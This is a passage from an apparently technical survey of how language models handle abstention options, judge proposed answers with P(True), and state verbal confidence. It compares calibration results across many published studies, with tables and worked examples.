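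Two of GPT-5-mini's replies show how it went wrong. It calculated the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198 and then picked 1.618 as the closest option. On a graph theory problem, it found the right answer, 3, and noted that 3 was not on the list. It then chose 6, the answer to a better-known version of the problem, because it assumed that was the intended answer. In both cases, the model had worked out the correct answer but used the list as a clue to what the examiner meant, even though the prompt had said what to do if no option was correct. It had some reason to do so, because exams do contain misprints and rounded numbers, and a scoring rule that offers 4 points for a correct answer suggests that one is listed.

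The experiment therefore helps distinguish between a model's uncertainty, its reading of the instruction and its willingness to decline. Analysing only reliably solved questions removes much of the uncertainty about the mathematics. Failures that disappear with a clearer instruction were probably due to how the model understood the task. Those that remain are better evidence of reluctance to decline. However, some models may have solved the original questions by working back from the options, and removing the right one would make them uncertain again.

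The failures were more common outside mathematics. In a set of 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini picked an invalid option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. This is consistent with the smaller losses that "none of the above" caused in mathematics, although the two question sets also differ in their number of options.

### When the prompt allows only A or B

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models no way to abstain. They offered two wrong options and the instruction to respond solely with A or B. A reply counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. These are success rates on simple arithmetic, in per cent, with the accuracy on ordinary two-option questions in the last column:

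| Model | Warned that the answer may be missing | No warning | Told to pick one regardless | Right option listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 100.0 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2-Math, 7B, base | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-Math, 7B, after RLHF | 53.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 89.1 |

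A warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from almost zero to 99%. The model could do the arithmetic with or without the warning, so the difference comes from how it understood the instruction. Góral and colleagues also replaced the numerical answer options with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time. It is very unlikely that they judged these nouns to be correct, so a choice under a strict format is poor evidence of what a model believes.

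Góral and colleagues see a conflict between training for helpfulness and critical judgement. The Qwen2-Math results fit this view, but a base model may also score well because it is worse at following the instruction to write only A or B. The DeepSeekMath results don't fit it. Without a warning, the instruction-tuned version succeeded on 12% of questions, while the version with further training on human preferences succeeded on all of them. Llama's higher rate when told to pick an option regardless is also hard to explain as better judgement.

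### Raising the cost of a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test of whether models respond to stakes. In its framework, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses up to 100. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above a threshold, which is 0.09 at a penalty of 0.1, 0.50 at 1, 0.91 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten models on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, and asked for a stated confidence with each answer.

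The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10, the decision to answer or abstain agreed with the model's stated confidence on only 12% to 62% of questions. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51, far below the threshold for answering, but its decisions were consistent with that threshold only 19% of the time. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence to decide made little difference to any of them.

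Wang, Zhou and colleagues then overrode the models' decisions by applying the threshold to their stated confidence, which improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-nano's average score, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that never answered would have scored 0. The improvement at high penalties thus shows that the models had answered too often, but is weaker evidence that their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The rule also can't work well when stated confidence is badly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 0.89, with an ECE of 0.50.

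### "I don't know" on medical questions

The wording of the option affects how often models choose it, even when all the other options are wrong. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult clinical cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Averaged over 17 models, the three wordings ranked in the same order on all three datasets.

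In another test, the prompt told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On average, they chose "I don't know" on 5% to 9% of questions and a wrong answer on 52% to 71%, depending on the dataset. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. The models may have abstained so rarely because exams and benchmarks usually don't penalise wrong answers, so learning from them does little to teach a model to abstain.

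Guo and colleagues also report that adding "I don't know" made several models choose wrong answers more often. For GPT-5.2, the direction of the effect varied. When it answered directly, wrong choices rose by 3 points on the clinical cases and fell by 2 on US licensing exam questions. When it reasoned first, they fell by 6 on the clinical cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions per dataset, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to abstention options. It reports that, on medical questions, they consistently increased the models' measured uncertainty and led to safer abstention, with a much larger effect than altering the questions themselves.

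Griot and colleagues (2025) argued that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tests two newer models on 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, the benchmark behind that argument. Some of these questions have no correct answer among the options, and others can't be answered at all.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
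|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 is much better on every measure, which weakens any general claim that models lack this awareness. But it failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, even though its ECE was low. ECE averages over the whole test, so good calibration on ordinary questions can outweigh failures on a smaller group of questions.

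### Adding the option to answerable questions

When every question has an answer, an "I don't know" option can help only if the model chooses it mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In replies that Wang, Hu and colleagues checked by hand, small chat models never answered "I do not know" when it wasn't a listed option, but often did when it was.

An abstain option affected more recent models much more on true/false logic problems than on four-option questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ordinary questions with "Unknown" as an added option. On four-option questions, the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. On true/false logic problems, they chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy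 fell from 79.4% to 59.5%.

Ling and colleagues then took the option away and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it on about 32% of these problems:

$$0.66 = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 0.32$$

The abstentions were still somewhat selective, because 66% is well below the models' usual 79.4%. Wrong answers fell from about 20.6% of all problems to 6.0%, and right answers fell by about 20 points. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the abstentions raise the total score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points. Accuracy alone doesn't show this benefit because it counts an abstention as a failure.

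Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate at which the models chose that option by at most 6.2 points. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstain because a third option is present, and that the option's meaning matters little.

The logic datasets normally include problems whose correct answer is "Unknown" because the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion, and the models chose that option on 85.1% of them. When asked why they had abstained on answerable problems, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem had no answer. They may therefore have been making a mistaken claim about the premises rather than reporting their own ignorance. The four-option questions came from other datasets, so the difference between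 the two formats may partly reflect the difference between logic and factual knowledge.

Free-form answers have a similar problem. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) used a prompt in which two of the worked examples had the answer "Unknown". The model then abstained fairly often on unambiguous questions, but its remaining answers were only slightly more accurate. Selecting answers by how often the model repeated them across samples worked much better, and let it answer 86.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

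### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better prompt could make abstention more selective. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4, and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 1.4/2 = 0.70. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it would have been wrong.

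The table compares this with telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions come from PopQA, a set of free-form factual questions, many about obscure subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission only | 29.0 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 46.8 |
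| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission only | 70.4 | 32.5 | 47.0 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Permission only | 0.2 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | I-CALM | 44.7 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

If a model abstained at random, the last two columns would add up to 100. For GPT-5 mini they add up to 134.5 with permission only and 144.4 with I-CALM. Under I-CALM, it would have answered about four in five of the questions it skipped incorrectly, compared with 55% of all questions. Permission alone made Llama 3 abstain on almost every question, so its low error rate has no practical value.

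A simple alternative to I-CALM is to withhold the answers with the lowest stated confidence. When both methods left the same number of answers, this alternative did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (32.3% wrong) and worse for Gemini and Llama 3. Zong, Li and colleagues report that I-CALM targets errors 28.7% better on average, but this is the mean of an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama 3.

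GPT-5 mini responded to the announced payoffs, though not as the threshold rule requires. Zong, Li and colleagues tried extreme values, apparently in a version without the five principles:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
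| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

A penalty of 100 had almost no effect, in line with RiskEval. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered many questions when it should have answered none. Announced payoffs can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but they can't set a precise threshold.

Abstaining doesn't necessarily improve the calibration of the remaining answers. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's ECE was 0.147 for the answers it gave and 0.104 when the forced guesses were included. Llama 3 showed the same pattern (0.497 and 0.446), while Gemini's remaining answers were slightly better calibrated (0.308 and 0.332). Suppose a model states 0.90 confidence on half the questions and gets 70% of them right, and states 0.40 on the other half and gets 40% right. Its ECE is 0.10. If it abstains on the second half, its accuracy rises from 55%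 to 70%, but its ECE doubles to 0.20 because only the overconfident answers are left.

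## Asking whether a proposed answer is true or false

An "I don't know" option lets a model decline before it commits to an answer. P(True) measures its judgement afterwards, about one particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues first have the model answer a question in free form. They then write a new prompt with the question, the line "Proposed Answer: George Washington was the first president" and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", and the probabilities of the two labels at that point give

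$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

This turns a free-form answer into a lettered question with two options, which avoids the penalties for alternative wordings and for length.

The format can also inherit the biases of lettered questions, such as a preference for the label A. The log odds of "true" are then a sum of three terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = e + b_{\text{label}} + b_{\text{true}}$$

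Here $e$ is the model's evidence for the answer, $b_{\text{label}}$ is its preference for the label or position assigned to "true", and $b_{\text{true}}$ is its tendency to call any answer true. Swapping the options reverses the sign of $b_{\text{label}}$, so averaging the log odds from both versions removes it. The average still contains $b_{\text{true}}$, which may be large in models that accept most wrong options as true.

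### Swapping the labels and changing the words

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, swapped the response letters on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt told the model to respond with X if an answer was correct and Y if it was incorrect, and the other reversed the letters. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the rank correlation between the two sets of log odds was 0.917 to 0.975. Where both versions gave a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, the verdicts agreed on 92.7% to 100% of answers. The choice of letter therefore had little effect on the ranking. But a constant shift in every score would not lower the rank correlation, and the agreement rate leaves out the uncertain answers, which a preference for one letter would flip most easily.

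The order of the answer options can affect a model's verdict more than the letters that label them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, found no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict. Changing the order shifted GPT-5-mini's yes/no answers by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the option listed last, but hardly affected most of the other models tested.

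When *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No" in questions about grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 49.0%. The wording made almost no difference when the prompt told the model to solve the problem first (80.3% and 80.0%). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some newer models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

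### Reading the label in the right place

P(True) can also fail when software reads the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty. Its default method quotes the question and the proposed answer, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

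The quoted MMLU questions carry their own instruction to answer with a letter, and three Qwen3 models usually began by following it. One of the letters A to D was the most probable token on 387 to 500 of 500 questions, depending on the model. On 129 to 215 of these, the letter was C or D, which doesn't stand for either true or false. On TriviaQA, which has no lettered options, the models were about to write "(A" or "(B", so the word "True" was again improbable. The table gives the average AUROC for the three models under different readings:

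| What serves as P(True) | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" at the start of the reply (default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False" in the same place | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Label A against label B in the same place | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| Label A against label B after "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

These models reach 0.87 on their TriviaQA answers when the researcher begins the reply for them and compares the two labels. With the default method, the same models appear unable to tell which of those same answers are right and which are wrong.

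Comparing "True" with "False" worked almost as well, although on MMLU the two words together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ratio between two very improbable tokens can therefore be informative, but it isn't always. In another test, Guo, Zhang and colleagues had models forecast whether a reader with only a short note would answer a question correctly. Rescaling the probabilities of improbable tokens left the ranking at chance (0.493), while beginning the model's reply for it raised the score to 0.615. The only way to tell whether the ratio is informative is to check it against graded answers.

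### Exam options and the model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues first tested this format by taking the right option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench and asking models separately whether each was true or false. Their largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar. The same models had done badly when "none of the above" was an option, so judging one answer at a time seems to be easier for them than judging that every listed answer is wrong.

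The models' own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, passages with a missing last word, mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks were harder to judge. Without graded examples from the same task, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Right answers scored noticeably higher than wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above 50%. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, although the prompt contained six general, handwritten examples.

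A model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects, which would make them harder for it to judge than exam options. A random exam option can be absurd, but the model found its own mistake plausible enough to write. Tests across models support this explanation, because answers written by smaller models were always easier to classify, whatever the size of the model judging them.

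Putting 20 graded examples from the same task in the prompt gave reasonably good calibration but improved AUROC much less. A change in the expected share of right answers would have this effect. If that share is π, and the model's evidence is L times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1 - \pi)}$$

In the test with exam options, π was exactly 0.5, so evidence with L = 4 justifies a P(True) of 0.80. If the model answers only 20% of questions correctly in free form, π is 0.2 and the same evidence justifies a P(True) of 0.50. Examples could show the model how often its answers to such questions are right. Correcting π multiplies the odds of every answer by the same factor, so it changes calibration but not the ranking of answers.

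Showing the model more of its own answers to a question also helped it judge a proposed answer. In one prompt, the question is who the third US president was, followed by five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model must then judge whether James Monroe is right. The list gives it alternatives to compare with Monroe, and shows that it wrote "Jefferson" twice. Performance improved significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on GSM8K and programming. Repetition may be harder to notice in those tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different.

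Larger models were almost always better at judging whether their answers were correct. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

### Where the model draws the line

Lu's data show that a cut-off of 0.5 means different things for different models. Lu drew eight answers to each question, kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and selected one of each. The model then judged each answer with "yes" or "no". These percentages, worked out from Lu's counts before any filtering, show how often "yes" was the more probable reply:

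| Model | Mathematics: right answers accepted | Mathematics: wrong answers accepted | Film actors: right answers accepted | Film actors: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 91.0 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 45.8 | 12.1 | 30.0 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 50.3 | 26.8 | 37.1 | 14.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 72.8 | 56.7 | 71.6 | 28.2 |

Every model accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, so the models can't have done this just by recognising hard questions. But the smaller Qwen model accepted most of its mathematical mistakes, and the larger one rejected more than half of its correct solutions. These rates come from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they would probably be better on a full test.

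A fitted temperature can't correct such a bias because, with two labels, it divides the log odds of "true" by a constant, which moves P(True) towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. Rejecting the wrongly accepted answers requires adding a constant to the log odds, and one could fit this constant on graded answers. Neither correction changes the AUROC, because both keep the answers in the same order.

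Lu's main experiment used a score computed from the models' internal activations and fitted to separate right answers from wrong ones. When a model's verdict on an answer conflicted with the truth, the score often matched the verdict. It ranked wrong answers that the model judged true above right answers that it judged false. A detector that seems to measure truth may therefore be measuring something closer to P(True).

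### The same answer from the model and from the user

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model usually has no explicit indication of whether it or someone else wrote a piece of text. Chat models do, because a chat template marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested how the template affects confidence.

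They began with letter probabilities on MMLU. Six open models answered in three ways: as base models, as instruction-tuned models with the same plain prompt, and as instruction-tuned models with the chat template. The ECE counts all four options:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
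| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points, of which instruction tuning caused 13.1 and the template 2.7. Instruction tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template raised it by 1.1.

The template had a larger effect when the researchers asked about a given answer. They placed each of the four options either in the assistant's message, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message. P(True) was higher in all six models when the option was in the assistant's message, by 0.070 to 0.312 and by 0.158 on average. Confidence rose by 0.181 when expressed as a percentage and by 0.268 when expressed in phrases such as "somewhat high". For percentages and phrases, the prompts also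 differed in wording ("your answer" or "the answer"), so the option's position may not explain the whole gap.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that the model trusts an answer because it appears to have written it. Their remedy is to let the model answer as usual and then present its answer as the user's when asking for confidence. The average ECE on MMLU changed as follows:

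| Measure | Base model | Answer shown as the model's | Answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

For P(True), the remedy closes about half of the gap to the base models without any training. It works mainly by lowering confidence. The reported totals over four options imply that mean P(True) fell from about 0.50 to about 0.34, while exactly a quarter of the options were right. The Brier score improved from 0.297 to 0.208, but assigning every option a probability of 0.25 would score 0.188, and only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B scored better than that. The study's three measures (ECE, Brier score and mean confidence) don't isolate how well P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones, so the remedy may not help a user tell them apart.

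Inserting every option keeps the answers identical in both conditions, but it also credits the model with answers it would never have chosen. Tests without a list of options are closer to normal use. These are the average effects on P(True) of showing an answer as the model's instead of the user's:

| Dataset | Rise in P(True) | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.195 | 0.142 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.071 |
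| MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.063 |

The effect goes in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on the model. On MMLU without options, P(True) rose by 0.203 for Gemma 3 4B and by only 0.006 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2 on ordinary MMLU, it rose by 0.076.

This result is the opposite of what one might expect from sycophancy, since a model that defers to users should rate their answers higher. Arguing with the model does change P(True). *Not One Belief* (2026) measured P(True) in Qwen2.5-7B before and after a second message about each of 200 trivia questions. Messages that tried to persuade the model lowered P(True) by 0.258 on average, while three other kinds of message changed the average by less than 0.01. P(True) fell by 0.845 when persuasion turned a right answer into a wrong one.

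### Whether a second pass is worth its cost

P(True) requires another run of the model, so it should beat the probabilities that the model has already computed. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five open models on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Each model chose the option whose text had the highest length-normalised probability, and then judged that choice as true or false. Phalod compared P(True) with the normalised probability and with the full product of token probabilities. These are the AUROCs:

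| Model | ARC: normalised | ARC: P(True) | ARC: product | TruthfulQA: normalised | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
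| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, P(True) gave the best ranking for the first three models. With errors limited to 10% of its answers, Qwen2.5 7B could answer 46.3% of the questions using P(True), compared with 33.4% using the product and 0.9% using the normalised probability. The last two models were right on only 28% of the questions, little better than guessing, so their failure to check their answers is less surprising.

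On TruthfulQA, the product beat P(True) for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means that wrong answers usually got a higher P(True) than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model that has learned one of the popular falsehoods in this dataset may also endorse it when asked, but offers this as an interpretation because TruthfulQA and ARC differ in other ways. Prompt wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on ARC. A prompt that described the task as auditing an answer raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620, whereas no model's AUROC on ARC changed by more than 0.026.

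The product is also used to select answers, which sometimes differ from those scored with P(True), so part of its advantage or disadvantage comes from the choice of answer. The comparison also leaves out letter probabilities, which are usually the stronger measure for listed options. In some settings, P(True) ranked answers better than the normalised probability but had a worse ECE or Brier score.

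### Training on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had argued earlier, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, that prompting isn't enough. They removed the options from MMLU and asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models whether their free-form answers were true. More accurate models had no better ECE and only slightly higher AUROC. Even the best prompted model had a much lower AUROC than the weakest model they had trained for the task.

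That training used about 20,000 graded answers and adjusted a small set of added parameters. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the simpler methods, and more data helped less after about 5,000. The trained models relied partly on the question itself. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, the resulting model still did surprisingly well, though it could only have learned which kinds of question tend to produce errors. Training on the real answers worked much better, so the full method also uses the answer.

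The trained models didn't need special access to their own knowledge. Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right. A well-calibrated P(True) after such training therefore shows that a model can assess answers, including other models' answers, but isn't by itself evidence of self-knowledge.

In later results, untrained models are better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Guo, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA without any training, though short trivia answers may be easier to check than free-form answers to MMLU. They also show that a low AUROC can come from the software, so a poor result for P(True) is a reason to check what the model was about to write. Calibration has remained weak. For instance, Wang, Ni and colleagues found that the P(True) of Llama 3.1 70B was well above its accuracy.

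Some corrections need no graded answers from the new task. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on several graded tasks to predict a suitable temperature for an ungraded one. They turned free-form answers into a next-token question, as P(True) does. The method slowed the model by only about 0.5%, and a version trained for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter one.

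## Asking the model to state its confidence

P(True) comes from the model's probabilities, whereas a stated confidence is a number the model writes as text, like any other word. After "Confidence:", a model might assign a probability of 0.55 to writing "95" next, 0.30 to "90" and 0.15 to "80". Software that always picks the most probable token would then write 95%. That 95% need not match the token probability of the answer, its P(True) or any other quantity inside the model.

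Stated confidence has the advantage that it can refer to a claim rather than its wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that when people say a vaccine will probably work, they are unsure about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine". A percentage can likewise cover every wording of an answer, so it doesn't fall just because the answer is long or can be phrased in other ways.

### Choices in the prompt

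Anyone who asks for a stated confidence has to settle several details of the request:

| Choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Form | A number, or a phrase such as "likely" that the researcher converts to a number |
| Scale | 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100, or a set of labelled ranges |
| Timing | With the answer, in a later turn, or in a separate conversation |
| Guesses | One answer with its probability, or several |
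| Reasoning | None, or reasoning before the confidence, sometimes with a confidence for every step |

The last option lowers overall confidence because it multiplies the confidence for each step. If a model gives each of five steps 95%, the result is about 77%.

### The first studies

In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic problems, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "high confidence". GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't become calibrated by copying human confidence. After training, it was reasonably well calibrated, and moderately so on new types of problem. Neither its token probabilities nor simple cues such as the size of the numbers explained this. Before the training, GPT-3's internal representations already separated right from wrong answers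 fairly well, which is tentative evidence that it learned to express information it already had. Lin and colleagues note that calibration doesn't guarantee an honest report, because a model could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models without any such training. The models answered trivia, science and TruthfulQA questions in free form, and their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what the study calls their conditional probabilities. Most of the services didn't provide token probabilities, so the study instead asked each question ten times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. Ten samples tend to inflate that share, although using 20 for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

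These are the ECEs on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Tian and colleagues say their ECE uses squared gaps, so the figures are best compared only with each other.

| Model | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, two guesses | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
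| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |

With one guess, stated confidence beat agreement in only three of the five models. Asking for four guesses and keeping the most probable one helped much more. Listing alternatives may make the model allow for error, and the probability it gives them may leave less for the first guess. But the ranking of GPT-4's answers by confidence hardly changed, so the extra guesses seem mainly to have reduced overconfidence. On trivia, asking for four guesses instead of one raised GPT-4's ECE from an already low 0.024 to 0.041.

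Asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a later turn raised its expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340, and having it reason before answering lowered the later-turn error only to 0.323. Verbal phrases worked about as well as numbers if the researchers converted them to probabilities well. GPT-4's phrases had an ECE of 0.148 when the researchers took the probabilities from a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used GPT-4's measured accuracy on other questions where it gave the same phrase.

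In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly stated confidence values between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. They suggest the models imitate how people talk about confidence. Over eight datasets, GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.520 and an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than chance. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627.

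Xiong and colleagues also compared a plain request with four alternatives: reasoning first, rating each step, giving several guesses, and judging the answer in a new conversation. None was best throughout. Giving several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, while judging the answer in a new conversation gave GPT-4 the most consistent gains. Part of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, as in Chhikara's test with and without options. When GPT-4 reasoned first on grade-school mathematics, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

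### What rounding to 90% costs

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in five groups of 20, with a different chance of being right in each group. The table compares a model that states the exact chances, one that always writes 90%, and one that uses only 95% and 90%.

| Group of 20 answers | Right | Exact | One value | Two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
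| 3 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Brier score | | 0.158 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | | 0.756 | 0.5 | 0.687 |

The model's overall accuracy is 75%, so stating 90% confidence every time gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. Stating 90% every time would look perfectly calibrated on a test where the model was right 90% of the time.

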